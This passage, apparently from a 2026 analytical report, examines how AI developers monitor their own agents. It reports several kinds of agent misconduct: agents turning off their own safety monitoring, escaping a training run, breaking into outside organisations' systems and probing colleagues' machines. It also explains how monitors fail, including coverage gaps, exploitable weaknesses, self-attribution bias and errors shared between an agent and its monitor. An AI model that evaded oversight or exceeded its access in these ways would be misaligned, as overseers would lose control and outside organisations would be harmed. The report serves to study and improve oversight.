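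For agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model, the researchers estimated that between 75% and 94% of the traffic was eligible for monitoring. The other 6% to 25% would have gone unmonitored, however good the monitor was. The monitor also did not cover reinforcement learning runs when the exercise started. The estimate's wide range suggests that even people with access to the code found it hard to establish what OpenAI was monitoring.

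Coverage of Codex was much better, with 99.2% of internal traffic eligible. But eligible traffic did not always get a review. METR estimated that a gap in the system left about 10% of it unreviewed from May to July. The share that the monitor actually reviewed was therefore about

0.992 × 0.90 ≈ 0.89

or 89%. In March, OpenAI had put its monitoring of internal coding traffic at 99.9%. Out of every 1,000 units of traffic, OpenAI's figure leaves one unreviewed and the researchers' figures leave about 107.

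The two figures could both be correct. OpenAI's figure predates the months in which METR found the gap. OpenAI may also have counted all eligible traffic as monitored, in which case the right comparison is between 99.9% and 99.2%, a small difference. OpenAI's staff had spotted the gap before the researchers arrived, and they fixed it during the exercise. So the company knew by 21 July that its monitor was missing part of the Codex traffic, and the public learned of it on 22 October.

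OpenAI also said in March that in five months of monitoring, no real conversation had triggered an alert of the highest severity and about 1,000 conversations, many of them deliberate tests, had triggered moderate alerts, according to IT Brief Australia. These figures were reassuring about coding agents, but they did not cover training runs, where agents began leaving each other messages in May.

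At least for Codex, the exercise gives real values for the first two of the five chances that determine whether a developer catches an action in time. Outsiders still have to guess the third, the chance that the monitor flags a harmful action it has read.

The reviewers also found weaknesses that an agent could have used to escape monitoring. For at least one of these, they could not check whether any agent had ever exploited it. OpenAI's agents twice weakened its monitoring during routine coding work, on 3 and 6 October, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*. OpenAI made these cases public within about two and a half weeks. It says it has no "satisfying explanation" for them yet and is assessing whether its models have a wider tendency to avoid monitoring, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety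 Alerts* (2026).

### What OpenAI let the evaluators publish

OpenAI received a 61-page report from the exercise, while the public received a broad summary ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI had the right to remove sensitive information from the summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed, although they had been free to do so in some earlier evaluations, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

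METR had worked under better terms only months before. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states at the start that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report says so. METR's August account of the Hugging Face agents carries a similar assurance about OpenAI. This assurance lets readers treat the published part as a fair picture of the whole. The evaluators could not give it on their own authority under the terms of the July exercise.

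Some secrecy here has decent reasons behind it. A full list of a monitor's weaknesses would help anyone who wanted to defeat it, and possibly future models that train on the text. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* also reports that the evaluators said the pilot was never meant to give the public full transparency about the system, and that they expect more openness next time. These reasons justify withholding the details of a weakness, but they do not obviously justify stopping an evaluator from saying that something important is missing.

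The summary published on 22 October passed on OpenAI's statement that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. METR and Redwood, whose evaluators had left in August, said they had not verified the repairs. A week later, according to Diario TI, METR corrected the summary, saying that OpenAI had fixed most of the vulnerabilities and that one fix was still in progress. The error may have been innocent, but for a week anyone who relied on the summary believed something false about the monitor.

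### METR at Anthropic

METR had run a similar exercise at Anthropic earlier in the year. David Rein, a METR employee, spent three weeks attacking some of the company's internal systems for monitoring and securing its agents, as METR (2026) reported in March. Anthropic gave him substantial access and made staff available to answer questions.

Rein found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic had patched some of them by the time METR published. METR concluded that none severely undermined the major claims in Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report for its Opus 4.6 model, which describes many of the systems he tested. The conclusion is favourable, but the words "severely" and "major" leave room for real damage to smaller claims. It is still stronger evidence than Anthropic's own assurances, because Rein was trying to break the systems.

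The exercise also produced records of agents carrying out hidden attacks. Catching an outsider's attacks is a somewhat harder test for a monitor than catching its own developer's.

Rein had examined only some of Anthropic's systems, so the verdict did not cover everything the company's agents did. The misconfigured tests in which Anthropic's models broke into three organisations dated back to April, only weeks after METR published its review in March, and involved newer models. The review could still have been sound, but a customer who took it as a judgment on Anthropic's monitoring in general would have been misled. Developers also replace their models so quickly that any such review goes out of date within months.

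### Which failures come from ownership

Much of this record is what one would expect of any large monitoring system in its first year or two, not only one run by the agents' developer. If OpenAI had hired another company to build and run the same monitors, that company's software would also have had gaps in coverage and weaknesses that a skilled attacker could find. The company might have taken longer to discover the gap in the Codex traffic, which OpenAI's own employees found. An alert like the one of 27 June would still have gone to OpenAI's on-call staff, who would presumably have made the same decision.

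The improvement between July and September is also weak evidence about the effect of ownership, because OpenAI owned the monitor both times. The change was mainly in where the company had switched it on. The September case does count against the strongest suspicion of in-house monitoring, that a developer's monitor will overlook whatever embarrasses the developer. The monitor flagged an escape from OpenAI's own training run, and OpenAI published the result and disclosed that it had halted training.

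Who owns the monitor seems to matter more in deciding what to monitor. OpenAI decided on its own that its hacking tests could run without misalignment monitors. The tests might have gone unmonitored even with an outside company, which could only have monitored what OpenAI connected to it. But the outside company would have known that the tests were missing, and a contract or a regulator could have required it to say so. As it was, the organisations that the agents might attack had no way to find out that nobody was reading the transcripts.

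When developers build the monitors, the clearest effect is on who learns what, and when. The warnings stayed inside OpenAI from 27 June until Hugging Face made its own announcement on 16 July. This was probably not concealment, because nobody at OpenAI had yet understood them. But the warnings went only to people who had reasons to keep the tests running, and no outsider had the chance to take them more seriously. The gap in the Codex traffic also stayed inside OpenAI, with no public mention for three months after staff found it.

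Replacing the developer's employees with outsiders would not solve this by itself. The two researchers from METR and Redwood did not work for OpenAI, and they saw its code, its monitor's instructions and much of its data. They still needed OpenAI's consent to disclose what the company had cut from their summary.

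## The developer's incentives

A developer can end up with a monitor biased in its favour even if nobody intends this. Someone has to decide how suspicious an action must look before the monitor flags it, and a company naturally gives more weight to harm to itself than to harm to other people.

### Where to set the threshold

A monitor typically gives each action a score, and the developer chooses the score above which the monitor flags. Suppose the score is the probability *p* that the action is harmful. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, H the harm from a miss and *s* the share of that harm that falls on the developer. If the monitor flags the action, the developer expects to lose (1 − p)F. If the monitor lets it through, the developer expects to lose psH. The developer therefore does better by flagging when

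psH > (1 − p)F, which is the same as p > F / (F + sH)

With F = 1 and H = 99, a developer that bears all the harm (s = 1) flags any action with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. If it bears a tenth of the harm (s = 0.1), its threshold rises to 1/10.9, or about 9%. The two monitors could run on the same model and be equally good at telling harmful actions from harmless ones, but the second lets through actions with a 1% to 9% chance of being harmful, which the first flags.

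If 1,000 actions each have a 5% chance of being harmful, about 50 of them will be. If each false alarm causes a loss of 1 and each harmful action a loss of 99, flagging all 1,000 causes 950 in losses from false alarms and prevents 4,950 in harm. A developer that bears all the losses from false alarms but only a tenth of the harm loses 950 by flagging the actions and 495 by letting them through. It therefore lets them through, which leaves the developer 455 better off but everyone together 4,000 worse off.

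Nobody at the company has to do this calculation for the monitor's alarm threshold to rise. Engineers complain about a false alarm on the day it stops their work, while a miss may never be noticed. A team that adjusts its monitor until the complaints die down will raise the threshold in much the same way.

When Anthropic added a slower second check to Claude Code, it accepted more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms. If, for illustration, one action in 1,000 is harmful, Anthropic's published rates imply that the customer avoids about 780 false alarms for each extra miss. If each false alarm takes a minute to handle, that saves 13 hours of work, so the change benefits the customer only if an extra miss does less harm than losing those 13 hours.

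### Who bears the costs

In the formula, the developer bears the whole loss from a false alarm, but in practice it often bears only part. If its share is *f*, its threshold becomes fF / (fF + sH), which is distorted only to the extent that *f* and *s* differ.

| Invented case, with F = 1 and H = 99 | f | s | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer bears all of both costs | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| An alarm stops the developer's own research, and most of the harm falls on outsiders | 1 | 0.1 | 9.2% |
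| The customer bears nine tenths of both costs | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1% |
| A scandal costs the developer twice the harm done | 1 | 2 | 0.5% |

By this reasoning, the bias should be worst inside the laboratory, where a false alarm delays the developer's work and a miss may hurt a company that has never dealt with the developer. OpenAI's hacking tests in July 2026 fit that description. In a product, the customer suffers from both kinds of error, and the developer may have no strong reason to prefer one to the other. However, customers can see false alarms but not most misses, so a developer that wants to please them may still set the alarm threshold too high.

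The formula also assumes that a flag prevents the harm. If staff respond in time to only half the alerts about harmful actions, the developer gains half as much from flagging, and the 9% threshold rises to about 17%. A company that is slow to answer alerts therefore has less reason to raise them.

Several things raise *s*. Agents can harm their own developer, as they did in July when they used one of OpenAI's internal services so heavily that it stopped working. Customers can also leave. OpenAI reports in its policy newsletter that business customers now bring in more than half of its revenue, and businesses are likely to care about an agent that leaks data. But a miss only damages the developer's reputation if people hear about it. If one miss in five becomes public and costs the developer 50 in lost business, the expected cost of each miss rises by 10 and the threshold falls from 9% to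 about 5%. The developer has some influence over how many misses become public, because it holds most of the records that would reveal them.

Investors could push a developer toward stricter or looser monitoring. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and OpenAI will probably follow next year, according to Malik, in *OpenAI Says Billing Error Let Users Get More Usage*. A listed company's share price may fall after a security scandal, but also after a product delay. Going public raises the cost of both, and it is hard to say which rises more.

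A court that made developers pay for all the harm their agents did would set *s* to 1. But *s* falls below 1 if victims fail to discover the harm, trace it to an agent or win their case. It also falls below 1 when the harm exceeds what the company owns. A company worth 1,000 that causes harm of 10,000 can pay for at most a tenth of the harm, however strict the law is. Liability may therefore do the least to deter the largest harms.

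### When a supervisor gains by staying silent

The formula treats the developer as a single decision-maker, but the people who run a monitor are usually not the people who train the agent or sell it. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985 working paper; journal version 1986) models this kind of arrangement as an organisation with a principal, a supervisor and an agent. The agent in this model is a worker or a department, not an AI system.

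The agent's output for the principal depends on its effort and on conditions that the principal cannot see. In good conditions, the agent can reach an ordinary target with little effort. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence of the conditions. It can hide this evidence but cannot forge it, so it can lie only by claiming that it found nothing.

The agent wants the evidence reported when conditions are bad, because it excuses a poor result, but hidden when conditions are good, because the agent could no longer get by with little effort if it came out. Let *b* be what the agent gains when the supervisor withholds the report, and *r* the reward the principal pays the supervisor for reporting. Whenever *b* is greater than *r*, the agent can pay the supervisor an amount between the two and leave both better off. With *b* = 50 and *r* = 30, a payment of 40 gives each of them 10 more than an honest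 report would.

The principal can raise the reward to *b*, reduce what the agent gains from the supervisor's silence, or make secret payments difficult. If hiding a payment uses up half of it, the agent's 50 is worth only 25 to the supervisor, who will report and take the reward of 30 instead. Tirole concluded that such coalitions may greatly reduce both the effort supervisors make and the communication within an organisation.

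In a developer's case, the principal could be the customer or the public, the supervisor the monitoring team, and the agent the team that wants to train or release the model. Both teams work for the same company, share a budget and often own shares in the firm, so they can collude without a bribe and lose nothing in hiding one. The company gains from silence whenever *b* exceeds the outside reward for disclosure, which may be zero, or negative if a report invites a lawsuit.

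The developer's managers are also a principal, and they have good reason to want bad news from their own staff, so we would expect reports to circulate fairly well inside the company but not to leave it. There is some evidence of this at OpenAI. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026), a Romanian account of Reuters reporting, five people familiar with the matter said that employees' security concerns had reached senior executives and the board. The concerns included overly broad access to internal documents and weak checks on some software tools. OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate systems with restricted access. Internal reporting does not always work, however, since the signs that OpenAI's staff saw in late May never reached the leaders who needed them.

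A supervisor can also agree not to monitor at all. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) ext
ends Tirole's model to cover an agent that pays the supervisor to stop monitoring. It finds that the principal can ignore this danger if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. AI monitors are cheaper than human supervisors, which is somewhat reassuring, but a developer also loses research time when alarms interrupt its work. OpenAI ran its July tests with the misalignment monitors off, so there were no reports to withhold. Nothing suggests that anyone there made a deal, but the result for Hugging Face was the same as if they had.

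### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how payment affects the people who check a company comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the most polluting factories must send the regulator an audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The regulator could bar auditors for false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000, so auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

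Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system for a random half of 473 factories during 2009 and 2010. They made four changes for this half:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
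- In the second year, the auditor's fee depended on accuracy and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

The other factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the experiment, the engineers took measurements at some of these factories too. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 93% of readings within the legal limit, including 73% in a narrow band just below it. The engineers found 19% in that band and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the limit. The reforms cut these false readings by about 80%.

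Many of the auditing firms worked in both groups at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. The same firm reported more pollution under the new rules than under the old ones, so the reforms did not work simply by attracting more honest firms.

Factories under the new rules also reduced their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties, made almost all the cuts, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the effect. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

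The researchers introduced all the reforms as a package, so the experiment doesn't quite show that someone other than the audited company should pay the auditor, though people often cite it as evidence for that. Their best clue about a single reform is that reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy payments began, but they did not randomise the timing. They also argue that some of the reforms would do little alone. Auditors could accept a higher fee without doing more work if nobody checked them. Even with checks, auditors known to be lenient would win business if factories still chose their auditors. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that auditors and the engineers checking them might eventually collude.

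The experiment also did not test factories that measure their own pollution, which would be the closest match to a developer's monitor. It compared outside auditors with other outside auditors, so it cannot show that an in-house monitor is worse than a hired one. It does show that a separate company can report falsely on a large scale when the company it audits picks and pays it. OpenAI chose and hired CrowdStrike to help validate its account of the July breach, which is the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. A large security company has more reputation to lose than a small environmental auditor. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can help in markets with few auditors, but add that recent American history suggests it is not enough without regulators.

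AI monitors can also become too lenient, even though they have no fees to protect. Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a blog post that draws on the Gujarat study, reports a test with 150 borderline cases. One AI system made a decision that its evidence did not quite support, and another audited it. In most versions, the audited system could then respond. In about 12% of cases, the auditor dropped its objection and approved the decision, sometimes with caveats, although the response contained no new evidence. A reminder to stay independent cut this to 4%. Without a response, the auditor wrongly approved none of 25 cases. That comparison is suggestive at best, since an auditor with a true error rate of 11% would still make no errors in 25 cases about one time in twenty.

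The remaining failures all came from cases about whether a developer had disclosed enough about a model's weaknesses before releasing it. Whoever decides what a monitor reads, including whether it sees the agent's explanation, can bias the result without changing the threshold. Developers make that decision for their own monitors.

### Facebook's video figures

Facebook's advertising business is a closer parallel to a developer's monitor, because the company measured its own product for customers who relied on the result. In September 2016 The Wall Street Journal reported that Facebook had for two years overstated the average time people spent watching videos. Facebook had divided the total viewing time by the number of people who watched for at least three seconds, instead of by all viewers. If 40 of every 100 viewers leave within three seconds, this method inflates the average by two thirds.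 Facebook told one large advertising group that it had probably overstated the average by 60% to 80%.

Facebook said the error had not affected what advertisers paid. Advertisers sued, arguing that the figures had led them to buy more video advertising, and Facebook settled for $40 million without admitting wrongdoing. It also gave outside measurement firms a larger role and agreed to an audit by the Media Rating Council, an industry body.

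Outside measurement had failures too. In 2025 Adalytics, a research firm, reported that leading verification companies had repeatedly failed to recognise automated visitors, so advertisers paid to show ads to bots. DoubleVerify, one of those companies, disputed the findings and sued Adalytics. The dispute leaves some doubt about the size of the problem, but advertisers who relied on a third party's figures instead of Facebook's still needed someone to check them.

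Companies may find errors faster when the errors cost them money. In November 2026, OpenAI discovered that it had been deducting too little from subscribers' plan allowances when they used its newest models. Malik reports that OpenAI had corrected the error barely a week after the models' launch, and that subscribers would now reach their limits up to 40% faster. Facebook's error, which made the company look better, lasted two years. Two cases prove little, especially as a billing error is easier to spot than a badly chosen average, but the pattern is what one would expect if companies look harder for errors that cost them money. If they do, a developer has less reason to look for alerts its monitor missed, because the harm usually falls on somebody else.

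### When developers accepted the cost

However, OpenAI has done several things that a company concerned only with its short-term interests would probably have avoided. After the July breach, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and cut one class of its computing allocation by 59%, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals how much researchers spend on AI coding* (2026). It later cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mediafax reports that OpenAI moved about a quarter of the engineers responsible for its production systems to security work in August.

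OpenAI is also paying to search its own records for past misconduct by its agents. The search costs $500,000 a day, which is a lot for an audit but less so for a company of OpenAI's size. The News International reports that the heaviest users of AI agents at OpenAI each use more than $7,000 worth of computing a day, so the search costs about as much as the computing of 70 such users. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI plans to devote more computing power to the search.

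The pauses are weaker evidence about the threshold than they seem, because they came after OpenAI knew that its agents had done harm. Under the formula, a developer that is 95% sure of harm should act whenever its own share of the harm exceeds a nineteenth of the cost of acting. In the example above, even a developer that bore 1% of the harm would act. A careful developer and a fairly careless one would therefore both have paused. They would differ over an action with a 5% chance of being harmful, and no public record shows how OpenAI treats such actions.

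OpenAI also had reasons of its own to stop. The agents had broken into its research systems too, and Hugging Face had already announced the breach. OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet for long once the evidence pointed to its agents.

OpenAI's retrospective review suggests that its incentives, at least under intense public attention, do not always favour silence. The company looked for more cases when it could have stopped at those already in the press, and it told over 100 organisations what it had found or suspected. Many of them presumably had no idea that an agent had been near their systems. OpenAI may also have expected regulators or journalists to find the cases eventually. Outsiders can't tell how it would have behaved with less public attention, or how many cases it examined and decided not to report.

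OpenAI's publications about its own failures have the same limitation. OpenAI tested a new monitor for long-running agents by replaying earlier misconduct, and reports that the monitor still missed some of it, which is an awkward result for a company to publish. It says every miss was of low severity but names no one outside the company who made that judgement. In one of these cases, the model connected to its user's other machines and tried unsuccessfully to get into other OpenAI employees' machines, with no good reason to do so. Some security teams would consider that more serious than OpenAI's rating suggests.

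The engineers in Gujarat exposed the auditors by repeating their measurements. Someone outside OpenAI could similarly rate a random sample of transcripts without seeing OpenAI's ratings. If OpenAI's ratings cluster just below the level at which it would have to stop a run or tell the public, and the outsider's do not, OpenAI's interests are probably biasing its judgement.

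## Shared errors between a monitor and the agent it watches

Even if a developer bears every loss its agents cause and chooses a fair alarm threshold, its monitor could still miss an agent's worst actions when the two make the same mistakes. If the agent at the dental-software firm takes "clean up old branches" to include the shared copies on the server, a monitor built on the same model may read the request the same way and find nothing to flag.

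### How much a second check adds

Consider the occasions on which an agent could take a harmful action. The action gets through only if the agent takes it and the monitor fails to flag it. Let *p* be the share of these occasions on which the agent takes the action, and *q* the share on which the monitor would fail to flag it.

Each failure is a yes-or-no event, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)) for the agent and √(q(1 − q)) for the monitor. If the failures were independent, both would happen in pq of the cases. The correlation ρ is the excess over pq divided by the product of the two standard deviations, so

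P(both fail) = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

If the agent and the monitor each fail on 10% of harmful cases and their failures are independent, both fail on 1% of cases. If the correlation between their failures (ρ) is 0.5, both fail on 5.5%. If ρ is 1, both fail on the same 10%, so the monitor catches none of the agent's failures.

The monitor's 10% miss rate is an average over all harmful cases, including many in which this agent would not have acted harmfully. With ρ = 0.5, the monitor misses 55% of the harmful actions the agent does take. A developer could therefore honestly publish a miss rate of 10%, measured on a broad set of cases, while its customers see a miss rate of 55% in use.

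Errors can be correlated even between systems that have nothing in common. Suppose a fifth of harmful cases are hard to recognise, and the agent and the monitor each fail only on a random half of those. Each fails on 10% of all cases, but both fail on 5%, so the correlation between their errors, ρ, is about 0.44. A monitor from another company would have the same problem if it found the same cases hard. The question about a developer's own monitor is therefore how much shared training adds to this existing correlation.

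### Rating an action in the conversation that produced it

The cheapest monitor is the agent itself, asked a follow-up question about what it has just done. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested how well this works. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic and two at MATS, a research programme in AI safety. They had models rate the same action in different formats:

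- In the baseline, the action appears in the user's message in a new conversation.
- In the "previous turn" format, the action appears in the model's own last message, and the user then asks for a rating.
- In the "same turn" format, the model produces the action and rates it in a single response.

The paper lists eleven models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all released by August 2025. In one coding task, the models repaired real software and rated the correctness of their repairs. In another, comments planted in the code encouraged them to write insecure code, and they rated how risky the result was. The researchers also used 200 prepared scenarios of computer use, half of which involved scam emails. They also used a simulated company inbox from which a model could leak confidential documents.

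The software repairs give the clearest result, because the software's own tests show which repairs work. The researchers measured AUROC, the chance that a rater scores a randomly chosen working repair above a randomly chosen failing one. GPT-5 scored 0.99 when it rated its own repairs in a new conversation, 0.92 when the repair was in its previous turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the repair in one response. Out of 100 such pairs, it would rank about one wrongly in a new conversation and about eleven in the same response. Its ratings rose most for the failing repairs, which a monitor is meant to catch.

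Some risk ratings moved much further. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a real leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline and at 0 when the leak appeared as the model's own action. Large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve code that followed the planted comments.

Telling the model who wrote the code made little difference. When the researchers kept the baseline format and only stated that the model itself or another model had written the code, average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. The bias comes mainly from the action's place in the conversation. Letting models reason more did not consistently reduce it.

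The bias was also strongest when the model had produced the action itself. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.99 when it rated GPT-5's repairs in the formats that had misled GPT-5. Developers that test their monitors on prepared transcripts, as Anthropic and OpenAI do with synthetic attacks, could therefore miss the bias, although the prepared computer scenarios did produce some.

Khullar and colleagues used simple tasks and did not test long sessions. They also had few cases in which a model did something seriously harmful without prompting, so the size of the bias in real misconduct is uncertain. But developers can mostly avoid the bias by copying the record into a new conversation. This takes more computation than asking a follow-up question, which reuses work the agent has already done.

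*Cross-Context Review* (2026) reports a similar result for ordinary checking of a model's work. Reviewing the work twice in the same session was not clearly better than reviewing it once, but a review in a new session did better than the repeated review. The language of the reviews also differed between the new-session and repeated conditions, which weakens the comparison.

It matters whether OpenAI's reviewing model receives the agent's context as a record to examine or as a conversation to continue. An outside reviewer with access to the monitor's instructions could probably find out quickly which it is.

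### Preferring one's own answer

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output higher than someone else's. The outputs differ, so the model may prefer its own answer because it is better. In self-attribution bias, the model changes its rating of the same action when that action moves to another part of the conversation, so a difference in quality can't explain the change.

Researchers who study self-preference have tried to address this by counting only cases where the model's own answer was the worse of the two. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that this method still confuses bias with the judge's ability. A model that got a question wrong probably does not understand it well, so it may pick a wrong answer no matter who wrote it.

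To separate the two explanations, they repeated four earlier studies with a control. Where the judge had given the worse answer to a question, they replaced that answer with an equally wrong one from another model. They measured self-preference as how much more likely the judge was to vote for its own wrong answer than for the replacement. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference that the earlier methods measured exceeded the control.

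The self-preference that remained after the control varied by model and task. On a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, voted for its own wrong answers 35.5% of the time, only 0.3 percentage points more than for other models' wrong answers. The larger Llama 3.3 70B voted for its own wrong answers 65.4% of the time, 23.3 points more than for other models' wrong answers. On news summaries, GPT-4 favoured its own inferior work less than other models' inferior work.

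Larger models tended to keep more of their bias. This is cause for some concern, because developers' monitors are larger than most of the models in the study. But the larger models made few mistakes for the researchers to examine (only 58 for Llama 3.3 70B). For subjective tasks, other language models judged which answer was better.

The critique does more to change the remedy than to reduce the concern, because a customer loses the same amount whether the monitor approved a bad action out of self-preference or because it did not understand the action. A different model of equal ability would help if the cause is self-preference. If the cause is poor understanding, the customer needs a monitor that understands the task better, since a rival's model with the same gap in its knowledge would also approve the action.

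### Errors that models have in common

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer. Across 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, pairs of models agreed 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In another set of results, covering 349 models and questions with more options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

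Having the same developer raised models' agreement on wrong answers by 2.2 percentage points in the 71-model set and by 6.6 points in the 349-model set. Sharing a basic design raised it by another 7.6 points in the larger set. The effect of a common developer seems real but modest on these exams. In the researchers' test of how 20 models rated the fit between CVs and job descriptions, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

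Accuracy mattered more in the 71-model set. The researchers estimated that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 74% of the time if each was one standard deviation more accurate than average, compared with 60% for two average models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. They started from an older one, error consistency, which compares how often two systems are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance:

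κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two systems that each fail 10% of the time agree by chance on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. When two systems fail equally often, κ equals the ρ in the joint failure formula, so these two would both fail on 5.5% of cases. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to account for the models' confidence in each answer and to stop counting two different wrong answers as agreement.

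They then compared each of 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. If this trend has continued, a monitor bought from a rival of the agent's developer is less independent of the agent than a customer would expect from the different brands. The researchers did not establish the cause of the trend, but they found that it was stronger in models trained to follow instructions and that the difficulty of the questions explained little of it.

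Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for how accurate those models were. For example, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions, with 51% right against 41%. The study shows a correlation, and the researchers say they can't prove that similarity causes the higher marks.

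A judge can overrate models with training similar to its own without preferring them. If it mistakes a wrong answer for the right one, it marks that answer as correct whichever model gives it, and models with similar training give that answer more often.

### Checking another model's work

Monitoring an agent is closer to checking another model's answers than to answering the same questions. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had models solve problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge, and had other models accept or reject the solutions. They measured a checker's benefit as the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. If a model gets 60% of its answers right and 75% of those the checker accepts are right, the benefit is 15 percentage points.

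For the strongest reasoning models in the study, the gain was largest when the checker came from a different family (a line of related models), smaller when it came from the same family, and minimal when a model checked itself. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or others in their family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

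The researchers think this may be because strong models already check their own work. They found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of those from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1% to 2% of those from older models. An error that survives this check is often one the model cannot detect, so having it check again helps little. If agents behave similarly, the harmful actions that reach a monitor will be those that passed the agent's own check, and a monitor with the same training will be least likely to catch them.

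The same reasoning might not apply to an agent that knows an action is forbidden and takes it anyway. A second copy of the model, acting as the monitor, could also recognise that the action is forbidden. None of these experiments, which used exam questions and puzzles, measured how often the copy would then report it.

### Monitors that read the same record

Two systems can also make the same error because they rely on the same false information. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026), a preliminary draft by two independent researchers, describes an agent that repeatedly tried to improve a product for simulated users. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but in 56% of them the users' results stayed the same or got worse.

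The researchers then tried a strong judge that read the agent's complete output, each change and its own earlier verdicts. It rejected 38% of the real improvements, and 44% of the rounds it accepted had made things worse. On a different task, where the files themselves showed whether the agent had succeeded, the judge accepted no failures. The judge was evidently capable enough but lacked the information it needed on the first task.

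This was a small pilot with a single agent, so the percentages may not carry over to other work. But the mechanism applies to any monitor that reads only what the agent wrote. In the Mythos 5 incident, the agent's reasoning misled the monitor, and it might have misled a rival developer's monitor too. OpenAI compares transcripts with network logs, which should reduce this kind of shared error even though OpenAI builds both the agent and the monitor.

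### Favouritism towards a model's developer

A monitor might also favour its developer's agents because of who made them. The published evidence is thin. *LLM Whisperer* (2024) asked language models to recommend products in categories where Google or Meta, which developed some of the models, sells one. It found no general bias towards the parent company, although Google's Gemma seemed to favour Google's phones and search engine more than Meta's models did. The models tested are now several generations old.

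*Value Leakage* (2026) includes a more recent and much larger test, in which models read a post that tagged either no company or one of six AI companies, then estimated how likely it was that language models would lead to artificial general intelligence by 2035. The estimates of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 did not change when the post tagged OpenAI. This is reassuring about those two models on that question, but the result does not cover models from other developers, and making a forecast is very different from deciding whether to raise an alarm.

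Some results that look like favouritism may come from shared errors. Kim and colleagues scored models by comparing their answers with those of another model, the judge, instead of the true answers. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the judge's own developer. The judge could not have favoured any of them, because it only supplied answers for the comparison.

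A developer or an outside reviewer could test a monitor for favouritism by changing only the names of the agent and its developer in a set of transcripts, then checking whether the monitor flags fewer of them under its own developer's name. Stated authorship had a small effect in the work on self-attribution bias, which suggests that the name would matter little, but that work did not use the labels to compare one company with another.

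### Ranking the arrangements

The table runs from the arrangement with the most shared error to the one with the least.

| Monitor | Evidence for its place | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same conversation | Khullar and colleagues found inflated ratings for a model's own bad work | Fairly strong, across several tasks and developers |
| Same model, new conversation | Lu and colleagues found the smallest gains when models checked themselves | Moderate, from open models on exams and puzzles |
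| Same family | Lu and colleagues found somewhat larger gains | Moderate, from the same models and tasks |
| Same developer, different family | Kim and colleagues found slightly more shared wrong answers than between developers | Weak |
| Rival developer | Lu and colleagues found the largest gains across families, but Goel and colleagues found that overlap grows with accuracy | Moderate for different families, weak for different developers |

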